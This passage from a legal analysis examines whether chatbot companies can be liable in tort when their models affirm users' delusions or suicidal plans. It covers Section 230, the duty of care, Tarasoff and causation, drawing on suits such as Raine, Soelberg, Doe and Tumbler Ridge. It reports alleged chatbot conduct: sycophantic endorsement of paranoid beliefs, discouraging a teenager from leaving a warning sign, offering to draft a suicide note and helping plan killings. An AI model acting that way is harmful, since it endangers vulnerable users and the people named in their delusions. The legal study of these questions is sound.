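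**Design.** Plaintiffs also argue that their objection is to how a company built its chatbot, whatever the chatbot's message. This argument is harder to make when the alleged defect is agreeing with users than when it is a lack of age checks, but the counterfactual test in *Designed to Agree* helps. If a model changes its conclusion to match the user's hopes, a jury can fault that sensitivity without deciding which conclusions people may hear. An order to reduce it would not require any particular opinion on religion, politics or a user's family.

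A chatbot answers one person and takes account of what that person has just said, whereas a film is the same for everyone. In *McCollum*, the court stressed that Osbourne had recorded his song years earlier and had not urged any particular listener to act in real time. A chatbot can urge a particular user to act during a conversation, so the older cases protect it less than Character Technologies suggested.

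On 31 March 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar* for a Colorado counsellor who had challenged a ban on conversion therapy for minors. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that a law regulating talk therapy according to the counsellor's viewpoint must survive strict scrutiny, which means the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Because the ruling protects speech as personal as therapy, it is now harder to argue that speech loses its protection just because only one person hears it. NetChoice, a technology industry group, reads the decision in *SCOTUS to Colorado* as a warning that governments cannot relabel speech as conduct.

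*Chiles* concerned a human speaker and a Colorado statute that favoured one viewpoint. The majority called its ruling narrow, but litigants are already testing its reach (Graves, Weinstein and Hedlin, 2026, *How Litigants Are Testing Conversion Therapy Ruling's Scope*). A rule that made companies liable whenever a chatbot agreed with a disfavoured belief would resemble Colorado's law, but a duty to take reasonable care with users who show signs of psychosis, whatever they believe, would not.

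Courts have sometimes awarded damages for dangerous words without proof of incitement. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station offered cash to the first listener to reach a travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing to reach him forced another car off the road, killing its driver. California's supreme court upheld the verdict against the station, ruling that the First Amendment does not excuse physical injury merely because the defendant caused it with words.

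*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) concerned a manual for contract killers, which a man had used to murder three people. A federal appeals court let the victims' families sue the publisher for aiding the murders. For the purpose of its motion, the publisher had conceded that it intended criminals to use the book.

OpenAI would distinguish both cases from harmful affirmation. In *Weirum*, RKO created the race and its disc jockey told listeners where to go, whereas Soelberg was already suspicious when he came to ChatGPT. Paladin sold instructions and conceded intent. *Weirum* is the more useful precedent for the Soelberg estates because it is a California negligence case and required no intent to harm. How much it helps them depends on whether ChatGPT urged Soelberg to do anything or only agreed with him.

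Courts have disagreed in criminal cases about whether a state can punish someone for encouraging suicide. Massachusetts's highest court upheld a young woman's manslaughter conviction in 2019 for pressing her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. Minnesota's highest court had held in 2014 that the state could punish people for assisting a suicide, but not for merely encouraging or advising it. OpenAI could cite the Minnesota decision against the California plaintiffs who rely on California's law against aiding or encouraging suicide.

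### Section 230 and text the service writes itself

Section 230 provides that nobody may treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a man libels his neighbour on Facebook, the neighbour can sue the man but not Meta. The protection covers only other people's content, and the statute counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. A company can therefore host some content and be a provider of other content on the same page.

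In *Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that a service loses immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content illegal. The housing site had helped create discriminatory listings by requiring users to select characteristics such as their sex from menus.

Section 230 seems clearly not to protect companies from liability for their chatbots' replies, because the company's own model writes them. Chris Cox, who co-wrote the law, agrees that it does not cover chatbots, according to Reason. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* reported in February 2026 that no court had explicitly extended the protection to generative AI output.

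Two rulings the following month show where Section 230 immunity may end. Judge Seeborg, who later ruled on the Soelberg estate's suit, issued both in cases about fraudulent investment advertisements on Meta's platforms. In *Suddeth v. Meta*, the plaintiffs complained that Meta's algorithms had spread the advertisements, and he held that Section 230 barred the claim. In *Bouck v. Meta*, the plaintiffs alleged that Meta's AI tool had written some of the false text, and he let the case continue. He reasoned that Meta had created that text, even though the tool would not have produced it without the scammers' ideas. *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, adds that Seeborg dismissed *Bouck* in June because federal securities law barred the claims.

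The facts of *Bouck* resemble harmful affirmation, in which the user supplies an idea and the software builds on it. Under Seeborg's reasoning, OpenAI would be at least partly responsible for creating ChatGPT's alleged remark about Soelberg's printer.

The best contrary argument is that a model only recombines what other people wrote, in response to a request the user chose. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a federal appeals court protected Google when its automated search summary placed a man's name beside text about a crime he had nothing to do with. On this view, a chatbot's output is a more elaborate version of that summary, and a user who brings a delusion to the chatbot is the source of the falsehood. According to *Reason*, law professor Jess Miers points to users who get round a chatbot's safeguards, and law professor Eric Goldman suggests that user and model create the output together.

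A company gains little by arguing that it and the user created the content together, because Section 230 does not protect anyone who created the content even in part. The comparison with search fails for a similar reason, since Google's summary copied words from a web page, while a chatbot that tells a man he is not delusional has written a new sentence about him. A company has a better argument when a user wrote the harmful text, such as the description of a Character.AI character the user created.

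Chatbot companies have been cautious about invoking Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia radio host sued after ChatGPT falsely linked him to embezzlement. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* points out that OpenAI won under ordinary defamation law without invoking Section 230, which avoided the risk of a damaging precedent. Character Technologies relied mainly on free speech and on the claim that its app was not a product. According to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026), one of Character Technologies' lawyers has since written that courts are growing more reluctant to apply Section 230 where AI tools contributed to unlawful content. Joshi's lawyers expect OpenAI to raise Section 230 anyway, and her complaint argues in advance that OpenAI creates the content itself.

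A company that raises both defences also risks contradicting itself, because it would claim the output as its own expression while attributing it to someone else. It could avoid this by basing its free speech defence only on its users' right to receive the output.

Section 230 has also become less useful for ending a lawsuit early. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal court hearing Lyons's suit, held that the statute is a defence to liability and not an immunity from being sued, according to Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026). A company that loses on Section 230 early in a case may therefore have to go through discovery and trial before it can appeal.

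### A prophecy and a neighbour

Suppose a man tells a chatbot that God has chosen him to lead a new church, and it replies that his calling is real. He stops taking his psychiatric medication and is badly hurt during a manic episode. If he sues over what the chatbot said, the First Amendment defence is very strong. In *United States v. Ballard* (1944), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not decide whether religious beliefs are true, so he could not ask a jury to find that his calling was false. The reply was also not incitement, because it did not call for lawless action.

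A user whose chatbot told him that God had chosen him has a stronger claim if it doesn't depend on theology. He could show that the model endorses any calling a user announces, or that it failed to respond to clear signs of mania that would have mattered just as much in a conversation about physics. If he told the chatbot he planned to stop his medication and it encouraged him, he could base his claim on that medical advice. Section 230 would at most protect the company from liability for what he typed, not for what the chatbot told him.

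Suppose a woman asks whether a named neighbour is a foreign spy, and the chatbot says he is. This is a claim about a real person that a court can check. *The Listener's First Amendment* distinguishes between harm caused by what a chatbot tells a user and harm caused by what it says about someone else, which is a matter for defamation law. The neighbour could sue for defamation without proving incitement. Under *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), however, a private person must show that the defendant was at least negligent, which rules out strict liability.

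In *Walters*, OpenAI argued that nobody could reasonably take the output as a statement of fact. The neighbour has one advantage over the radio host in that case, because the woman believed the chatbot's reply about him. But she already suspected him, so the company would say that the reply barely changed her opinion. His claim would be worth more if she showed the reply to his employer.

Section 230 is unlikely to defeat his claim, because he is suing over the false confirmation, which the chatbot generated. The woman supplied the name and the suspicion. The Regional Court of Munich took a similar view of Google's AI-generated search summaries, which had falsely tied two publishers to scams. It treated the summaries as Google's own content and temporarily barred Google from repeating the claims, Techdirt reported in July 2026.

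If the woman attacked her neighbour, he would want compensation for his injuries more than for his reputation, and would have to sue for negligence or a defective product. The company would argue that a false statement about espionage is not a call to violence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to exclude all false statements from First Amendment protection, but several justices distinguished lies that cause a specific harm, such as fraud. The neighbour could use that distinction to argue that a false accusation against a named man can lose protection without meeting the test for political agitation. Suzanne Adams's estate could make the same argument about the printer, but it would also have to show that OpenAI owed her a duty of care.

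## The duty of care to users and to third parties

A company is liable for negligence only if it owed the injured person a duty of care. Judges normally decide whether a duty exists, so they can end a claim before a jury considers how careful the company was. OpenAI has asked judges to do this in suits over two mass shootings.

### Three sources of duty

Anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical injury must ordinarily take reasonable care to avoid causing it. A driver owes this duty even to pedestrians she has never met. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

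General, companion and therapy chatbots can all endanger users or third parties by affirming what a user believes or wants. ChatGPT, a general chatbot, might tell a man in a psychotic episode that his family is plotting against him. A companion chatbot might endorse a lonely user's wish to die, and a therapy chatbot might agree that a patient can safely stop his medication. These cases differ mainly in how easily the company could have foreseen the danger. A company that offers therapy expects some of its users to be ill, whereas OpenAI has to infer this from the size of its audience and from what users type.

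Judges can make exceptions to the general duty. In California they weigh factors from *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), such as how foreseeable the injury was and how much a duty would burden the defendant and the community. An exception has to make sense for a whole category of cases, so OpenAI could not get one just by showing that it had been careful in a particular conversation.

The general duty does not require anyone to rescue a stranger, so companies prefer to describe these cases as failures to intervene, while plaintiffs describe them as harmful acts. Affirming a belief is an act, because the chatbot has to produce a reply. *Weirum*, the case about the radio station's race, also helps plaintiffs. The court held that the station owed a duty to other motorists because it had created the danger, so the dead driver's family did not have to show a prior relationship with the station. Suzanne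 Adams's estate could use the same reasoning if ChatGPT's replies made her son more dangerous. If ChatGPT only failed to talk him out of his beliefs, the estate would need another basis for a duty.

A special relationship, like that between a hospital and a patient or a school and a pupil, can create a duty of care. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), a student with paranoid delusions had attacked a classmate. California's supreme court held that universities must take reasonable care to protect students from foreseeable violence in class. The court looked for a relationship in which one party depends on the other, who controls the means of protection. It added that these relationships have definite boundaries and often benefit the party that owes the duty.

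A general chatbot fits that description poorly. Most of its users want help with an email or a recipe, and almost anyone can become a user. A companion chatbot fits better because the company profits from users' attachment and controls what the chatbot tells them. However, the company has much less control over users' surroundings than a university has over a classroom. The case for a special relationship is strongest for a therapy chatbot, particularly if a clinic prescribes it and monitors the patient.

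OpenAI can cite *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988) in its defence. The California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to prevent his death, partly because they were not professional therapists. A company could compare its general-purpose chatbot to the pastors. But the ruling mainly concerns a duty to prevent a suicide, so it is less useful to a company whose chatbot allegedly encouraged one.

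The third source of duty is an undertaking. Someone who volunteers to protect another person must do it with reasonable care if that person relies on the help, or if careless help increases the danger. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed in June, includes a claim of "negligent undertaking".

A company that offers a therapy chatbot as treatment has clearly undertaken to help. A company that offers a companion chatbot promises less, since it can provide an entertaining companion without promising to keep anyone safe. The developer of a general-purpose chatbot undertakes only what it has started to do. If it tells parents that it will alert them when a child is in danger, for example, it must run the alerts with care, but it has not promised to treat the child.

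### When the company knows about a crisis

Reasonable care depends on what the company knows about the user. "Trust your instincts" is harmless advice for someone choosing a sofa, but dangerous for a man who has just written that his neighbours are poisoning him. Once the company knows he is in crisis, it can no longer defend the reply as suitable for most people.

Knowing that someone is in danger does not usually create a duty to rescue them. A stranger who finds a suicidal person's diary, for example, can legally put it back. A chatbot company differs because it keeps replying to the user after it learns of the danger, and a court can ask whether it was reasonable to continue in the same way.

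A company's knowledge about a user may also be spread across several of its products. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who tells one model things suggesting that she is suicidal, and a week later gets information that makes suicide easier from a second model on the same website. He thinks the question is whether the developer could and should have noticed the signs and stopped all its models from helping her, regardless of which model she told. The same reasoning applies when a user describes his delusions to one model and another later affirms them.

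Plaintiffs cite several kinds of evidence that a company knew a user was at risk. Zane Shamblin's parents, who sued OpenAI over his suicide, point to the extensive data the company had accumulated about his suicidal thoughts, according to McGuireWoods. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a father alleges that Google flagged his son Jonathan's account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. Jonathan had what the complaint calls a romantic relationship with the Gemini chatbot, which allegedly encouraged him to take his own life so that they could be together. Lior (2026) discusses the case in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*.

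Stored messages are the weakest evidence of what the company knew, because its employees may never have read them. An automated flag is stronger, and a human reviewer's decision is stronger still. A plaintiff can also succeed by showing that the company should have known, but the court must then decide how many of its flags a reasonable company would review.

A company might avoid learning about harm if that knowledge would increase its liability. Lior recognises that a broad duty could discourage companies from monitoring conversations, although she expects courts to reject deliberate ignorance as an excuse. Ramakrishnan is more pessimistic and thinks any liability to pay compensation gives developers a reason not to investigate the harm they cause. He suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that injured someone and had not taken reasonable steps to discover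 and disclose the harm.

### A wider duty for humanlike wrongdoing

Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability for AI because negligence is flexible enough to cover everything a general-purpose model might do. But the duty of care is much narrower when nobody suffers physical injury, and negligence law then compensates distress or financial loss only in limited circumstances.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the problem with a famous stock trader who also trains parrots. A parrot escapes and makes plausible remarks about the markets, and a listener invests because of them and loses money. The trader owes her nothing, even if he carelessly left the cage open. Current law treats a developer whose model defrauds people the same way, which Ramakrishnan thinks is plainly wrong.

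He proposes that developers owe a duty to take care not to release models that do things that would be crimes or intentional torts if a person did them. Alternatively, the duty could cover behaviour that violates people's clear expectations of safety. He rejects a general duty to avoid causing distress, because it might let people sue OpenAI for withdrawing GPT-4o after they became attached to it.

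Ramakrishnan's best argument is that the developer created the model that caused the harm. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed victims of fraud to sue an investment bank for carelessly supervising the employee who had deceived them. A bank only hires its employees, whereas a developer creates its model's dispositions. Ramakrishnan also points out that many developers have promised governments that they will guard against this kind of behaviour.

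The proposal works better when a chatbot affirms a user's intentions than when it affirms a user's beliefs. Encouraging suicide is a crime in California, so a model that urges a suicidal user on does what the law already forbids people to do. But a friend who sincerely tells the tenant that her claim against her landlord is strong has committed no crime or intentional tort. Deceit requires the speaker to know that a statement is false, or at least not to care whether it is true. The tenant would need evidence of something equivalent in the model, such as written reasoning that the deadline had passed, followed by an answer that she would win.

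Sycophancy also differs from the intentional infliction of distress, since agreeing with everyone is not an attempt to cause distress. The alternative based on safety expectations could cover more affirmations, but, like the consumer expectations test, it would protect people less as they got used to flattery.

The ordinary duty already covers affirmation that leads to death or physical injury, so neither version is needed in those cases. The change would matter most to users who lost money and to people who suffered months of fear without being physically injured.

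### A malfunction rule for proving carelessness

Ramakrishnan's second proposal concerns breach. A plaintiff normally needs evidence of what the company did wrong, and usually an expert to explain it. Suitable experts may be scarce because many independent AI testers used to work for the leading developers and depend on them for access to the models.

Under Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, proof that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way would be enough for a jury to find its developer careless, though the jury could still find for the developer. In a more aggressive version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

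The idea comes partly from *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel of flour falls out of a warehouse window, the injured pedestrian does not have to explain exactly what the workers did wrong, because barrels rarely fall out of windows when people handle them carefully. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples of a malfunction, which closely resembles the Soelberg case, a chatbot validates an obviously psychotic user's baseless belief that his mother is conspiring to kill him, and he kills her.

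The doctrine suits that example because the belief is absurd and the illness is evident from the conversation. It would be less useful to the tenant, whose mistake about a deadline looks like one any client might make. Courts could also do harm by applying it to plausible suspicions, because a developer that feared automatic blame for agreeing with users might train its model to dismiss those who are right.

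Res ipsa loquitur is also harder to apply to chatbots for a statistical reason. A falling barrel suggests carelessness because careful workers seldom drop one, but even the better chatbots sometimes endorse delusions. Moore and colleagues found that in difficult conversations, the rate of harmful replies was 50% for GPT-4o and 16% for GPT-5.4. If those were the rates for a careless company and a careful one, a harmful reply would be only about three times as likely to come from the careless company. If the careful company's rate were one in a thousand, it would be 500 times as likely. The case for applying the doctrine will therefore become stronger as developers learn to prevent these replies.

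Even a clear malfunction would prove only breach, not the other elements of negligence.

### *Tarasoff* and the states

The best-known American case on protecting third parties from a professional's client is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital, told the clinicians treating him that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. They notified the campus police, who spoke to him, found him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her family, and he killed her in 1969.

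Her parents sued, and in 1976 California's supreme court ruled that they could have a claim against the therapists. A therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the potential victim. The therapist's relationship with the patient was enough to create a duty to someone the therapist had never met. An earlier ruling in the case had described a duty to warn, but the court broadened it because a warning may not always be the right response.

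California put the rule into a statute in 1985. Since 2013 the statute has described only a duty to protect, which a therapist can satisfy by making reasonable efforts to notify both the victim and the police.

Lior counts 29 states where therapists have a duty to warn or protect third parties, 17 that let therapists disclose a threat without requiring it, and four that recognise neither. North Carolina's appeals court, for example, refused to recognise a psychiatrist's duty to warn third parties in *Gregory v. Kilbride* (2002).

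States also disagree about how specific the danger must be. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), California's supreme court rejected a claim that a county should have warned local families before releasing a young offender who had threatened to kill a child. The offender had not said which child, so the county had no identifiable person to warn.

### Extending the duty to AI companies

Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, argues that AI companies should have a similar duty when they determine that a user poses a serious danger to others, and possibly when he poses a danger only to himself. The company might restrict his account, or alert the police or an emergency contact. She bases this duty on the company's special knowledge of the danger and its responsibility for the user. Under her approach, a court could consider how people at the company responded to a warning sign without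 first deciding whether a chatbot is a product or why a model wrote a particular sentence.

Her critics can reply that no clinical relationship exists. A therapist is trained to assess patients and may be able to start the process of confining one. OpenAI can't assess users or have them confined, though it has the full conversation and can close the account. Knowing about a threat also seems too broad a basis for the duty. A phone company might learn of a threat, but few people would want it to listen for one. The best reason to treat a chatbot company differently is that its product takes part in the conversation and may be making the user more dangerous.

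Violence is also hard to predict. Lior acknowledges that even trained therapists struggle to predict it, and a content moderator who reads a few messages has less information than they do. Many users write about violence because they are drafting a thriller or venting about a boss, and many threats name no victim.

At ChatGPT's scale, even a small error rate would lead to mass reporting of harmless users. Suppose 100 of its 700 million weekly users were going to attack someone this year, and a detection system caught 90 of them but wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others. If OpenAI reported every flag, it would send the police the names of about 700,000 harmless people, or nearly 7,800 for each attacker it caught. Human review would reduce that number, but the reviewers would have to read many private conversations.

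Lior argues that the usual privacy objection to a duty to warn is weaker for AI companies than for therapists. *Tarasoff* forced therapists to break a professional promise of confidentiality, but AI companies owe their users much less confidentiality, so the duty would conflict less with their other duties. This describes the law accurately, but it is a weak reason to disclose more. People tell chatbots things they would tell a therapist, and someone with violent thoughts may be less willing to discuss them if he expects a visit from the police. Lior shares some of this concern and warns that a broad duty could encourage surveillance and give governments access to sensitive conversations. She would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have flagged as dangerous.

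These objections are much stronger against a duty to report users than against a duty to stop affirming them. A novelist whom OpenAI mistakes for a killer may suffer serious harm if the company calls the police, but he loses only some help with his plot if ChatGPT becomes more cautious with him. A court could therefore refuse to require any police reports and still hold that a company must not keep encouraging a user who appears dangerous.

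### The stalking victim who warned OpenAI

In *Doe v. OpenAI*, a woman alleges that GPT-4o affirmed her former boyfriend's delusions and that OpenAI failed to act. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* quotes her complaint at length. The man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, believed he had invented a cure for sleep apnoea. GPT-4o allegedly told him that powerful people were after him and, when his family urged him to see a professional, that he was a "level 10 in sanity". Doe also alleges that it wrote clinical-style reports portraying her as abusive and dangerous, which he sent to her family, colleagues and clients.

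In August 2025 OpenAI's automated system flagged the man's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and deactivated it. According to Doe, an employee reviewed the account the next day and restored it, although the chats named people he was targeting. On 13 November she reported him to OpenAI. The company allegedly called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and promised appropriate action, then did nothing. Police arrested him in January 2026, and he faced four felony counts involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. A court found him unfit to stand trial and committed him to a mental health facility. He was due for release because of a procedural error by the state.

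The complaint begins with negligent entrustment, the claim people bring against someone who lends a car to a drunk driver. This claim fits the facts well because restoring an account is an act, so Doe would not need *Tarasoff* to argue that OpenAI owed her a duty. OpenAI's promise could also support a claim based on an undertaking if she relied on it, for example by not seeking help elsewhere.

OpenAI says it suspended the account on 8 April 2026, when it first learned of the situation. That seems to conflict with Doe's account of her November report, unless by "the situation" the company meant his approaching release. Doe sued on 9 April. At the emergency hearing on 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn kept the account locked and ordered OpenAI to give her lawyers the chat logs by 17 April, according to Bloomberg Law. The press does not seem to have reported the outcome of the next hearing, set for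 6 May.

Law professor Eugene Volokh doubts that most of her claims will succeed. He classifies her injuries, though serious, as emotional distress without physical injury, which falls into the gap in liability that Ramakrishnan wants to close. He also thinks the First Amendment generally bars negligence claims based on the content of speech. He thinks she might do better with a claim for negligent defamation over what ChatGPT told the man about her, but her complaint does not include one.

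### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Two of the victims were relatives, and she shot the other six at a school. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 after she described scenarios involving gun violence. Its staff had considered telling the police but decided against it. She later opened a second account. After the shooting, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly apologised for not alerting the police.

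Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California. Thirty more suits followed in early September after mediation failed (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). The provincial government sued in October.

The central claim in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is that OpenAI should have reported the shooter. The plaintiffs allege that the company rejected two recommendations to refer her account to Canadian police, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI replies that its reviewers had not seen "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for contacting the police. The plaintiffs also accuse the company of aiding the attack and allege that ChatGPT kept engaging with her violent plans. That ChatGPT affirmed a false belief is not a prominent allegation in these suits.

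OpenAI first argued, in September, that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company said the cases raise questions of British Columbian law and policy. If the court agrees, the cases will do little to clarify how far *Tarasoff* extends in the United States.

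OpenAI's argument about duty became public on 7 December. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) quotes the company's denial that it owes the "special duty to warn" that applies to a psychotherapist when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

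Those figures are good evidence against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, although 1,800 refusals do not rule out harmful replies to other messages. They are a weak defense to the claim about reporting, because a company that refused one user 1,800 times had many opportunities to notice that she might be dangerous, even if no employee saw most of the refusals. The lack of a named victim helps OpenAI more, because *Thompson* limits the duty to warn potential victims. The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI did not need a victim's name to call the police.

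Privacy law may be less of an obstacle to disclosure than companies suggest. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the quoted chats secret, a decision also covered in The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a federal law on the privacy of electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. Where the Act does apply, it allows but does not require a provider to disclose messages to the authorities if the provider believes in good faith that someone is in immediate danger of death or serious injury.

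### The Florida and North Carolina suits

In September 2026, OpenAI argued in the Florida State University suit that it could not have foreseen the attack and had no duty to warn. That defence is stronger there than it would be in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where OpenAI staff had discussed the user before she attacked anyone. But the Florida plaintiff also says that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan. If she can prove that, she can argue that OpenAI helped create the danger, and she may not need to prove that it had a duty to warn.

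A survivor of the shooting filed a separate federal suit in August against OpenAI and more than a dozen affiliated companies (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Both suits allege that ChatGPT helped plan the shooting, so a win for either plaintiff would not necessarily establish that affirming a user's beliefs is enough for liability.

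The North Carolina complaint, from November 2026, alleges that ChatGPT fed the woman's delusions that her husband was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, then gave her a plan for murdering him, according to Law360's summary. Unlike the victims of the two mass shootings, the husband was identifiable from the conversation, as Tarasoff was. If North Carolina law governs the case, *Gregory* is an obstacle to any claim that OpenAI should have warned him, but it has little bearing on a claim that ChatGPT created the danger.

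The two alleged stages of the conversation also need different proof of carelessness. A chatbot that believed the wife at first may have behaved reasonably, because some husbands are abusive and some do try to leave their wives with nothing. Her lawyers or her husband's would have to show what in the conversation revealed that she was delusional. At the second stage, they would not need an expert to show that a murder plan was a malfunction.

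## Causation and the user's own responsibility

A plaintiff who proves that a company was careless, or that its chatbot was defective, must still prove that the fault caused the injury. Negligence and wrongful death claims against chatbot companies will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Causation is particularly hard to prove when the chatbot affirmed a harmful belief or intention, because the user already held it.

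### Whether the harm would have happened anyway

Under the usual test of factual causation, the plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's fault. Jurors in the Soelberg cases would therefore consider what would probably have happened if ChatGPT had questioned Soelberg's suspicions instead of endorsing them.

An injury can have several but-for causes. Soelberg's illness does not rule out ChatGPT as a cause of the deaths, just as an icy road does not rule out a speeding driver as a cause of a crash.

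California juries decide whether the fault was a "substantial factor" in the harm, meaning that a reasonable person would think it contributed more than trivially. This is usually no easier to prove than but-for causation, since a fault does not count if the same harm would have happened without it. The exception is when independent causes were each enough to produce the harm. If two people start separate fires that merge and destroy a house, both are liable if either fire would have destroyed it alone. The same reasoning would apply if a man acted on a delusion after a chatbot and an online forum had each given him enough encouragement to do so.

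### When a suicide or crime breaks the chain

Legal causation, often called proximate cause, limits liability to the kinds of harm whose risk made the conduct careless. A later act by someone else, especially a deliberate one, can break the chain between the fault and the injury. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, even a crime does not break the chain if the likelihood of that crime was one of the reasons the conduct was careless. Someone who lends a gun to a man in a rage cannot escape liability just because the man chose to fire it. Suzanne Adams's estate can make the same argument if it proves that OpenAI should have foreseen violence against the people in a user's delusions.

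Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger injured in a train collision lost his sanity and took his own life eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that the collision was not the legal cause of his death.

Courts have since recognised exceptions. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court held that a careless defendant is liable for a suicide if the carelessness caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse, but not if the person could still control the act. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the family need only show that the distress was a substantial factor in the suicide. Hospitals and jails can also be liable for the suicides of people in their care, because they are supposed to guard against suicide.

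*Tate* is awkward for the families suing OpenAI. Evidence that a user discussed his plans with ChatGPT for months helps to prove its influence, but OpenAI can cite the same conversations to show that he acted deliberately. The argument about foreseeable crimes is better for the families. If ChatGPT's design was careless because of the risk of suicide, it would be odd to excuse OpenAI because a suicide then occurred.

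A defendant is also liable for injuries that are worse because the victim was unusually fragile. A careless driver who knocks over a pedestrian with brittle bones has to pay for the fractures, even if most people would only have had bruises. A federal appeals court applied this rule to mental illness in *Steinhauser v. Hertz* (1970), in which a 14-year-old girl developed schizophrenia after a minor car accident. The court held that she could recover damages even if she was already predisposed to the illness, but that jurors could reduce the award if she would probably have developed it anyway.

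The rule could help a Californian with bipolar disorder who sued OpenAI in July 2026. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide, according to Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm*. OpenAI could not defend itself by showing that a healthy man would have ignored the replies, but it could still argue that he would have had the same episode without them. The defense could make a similar argument in Emily Lyons's case, because her lawyers wrote that ChatGPT created a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe", as The Answer San Diego reported.

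### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life on 11 April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they allege that his conversations with ChatGPT changed over seven months:

- **September 2024.** He began using ChatGPT regularly, mainly for schoolwork.
- **Late autumn.** He confided that he felt lonely and numb. When he wrote that it calmed him to know he could end his life, ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find solace in imagining an "escape hatch".
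- **January 2025.** ChatGPT began to discuss methods of suicide with him.
- **March.** He uploaded photographs of injuries from suicide attempts, and it continued the conversation.
- **April.** It told him that he did not owe his parents his survival, and offered to draft a suicide note. In their last conversation it gave him technical help.

The Raines complain about both affirmation and instructions. OpenAI could argue that their son would have found instructions elsewhere, but it would have a harder time arguing that he would have found another confidant that was available day and night and affirmed what he said.

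Fortune (2025) reported that, by the family's count, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. OpenAI's systems also flagged 377 messages for self-harm content. These totals are weak evidence of causation because a reply urging him to call a suicide hotline would count as a mention, and the flags are mainly relevant to what OpenAI knew.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's rules. They say that in May 2024 OpenAI replaced an instruction to refuse to discuss self-harm with one to keep the conversation going, and that on 12 February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content. Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April, with a tenfold increase in messages containing self-harm language. But his overall use also grew perhaps tenfold, so the share of such messages may barely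 have changed. Worsening depression could also explain the increase in his use.

One exchange is much better evidence of causation. Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans in his room so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT allegedly urged him not to leave it, and suggested that their conversation be the first place where someone really saw him. If the full transcript confirms this, jurors can consider a specific moment when a different reply might have led his family to intervene.

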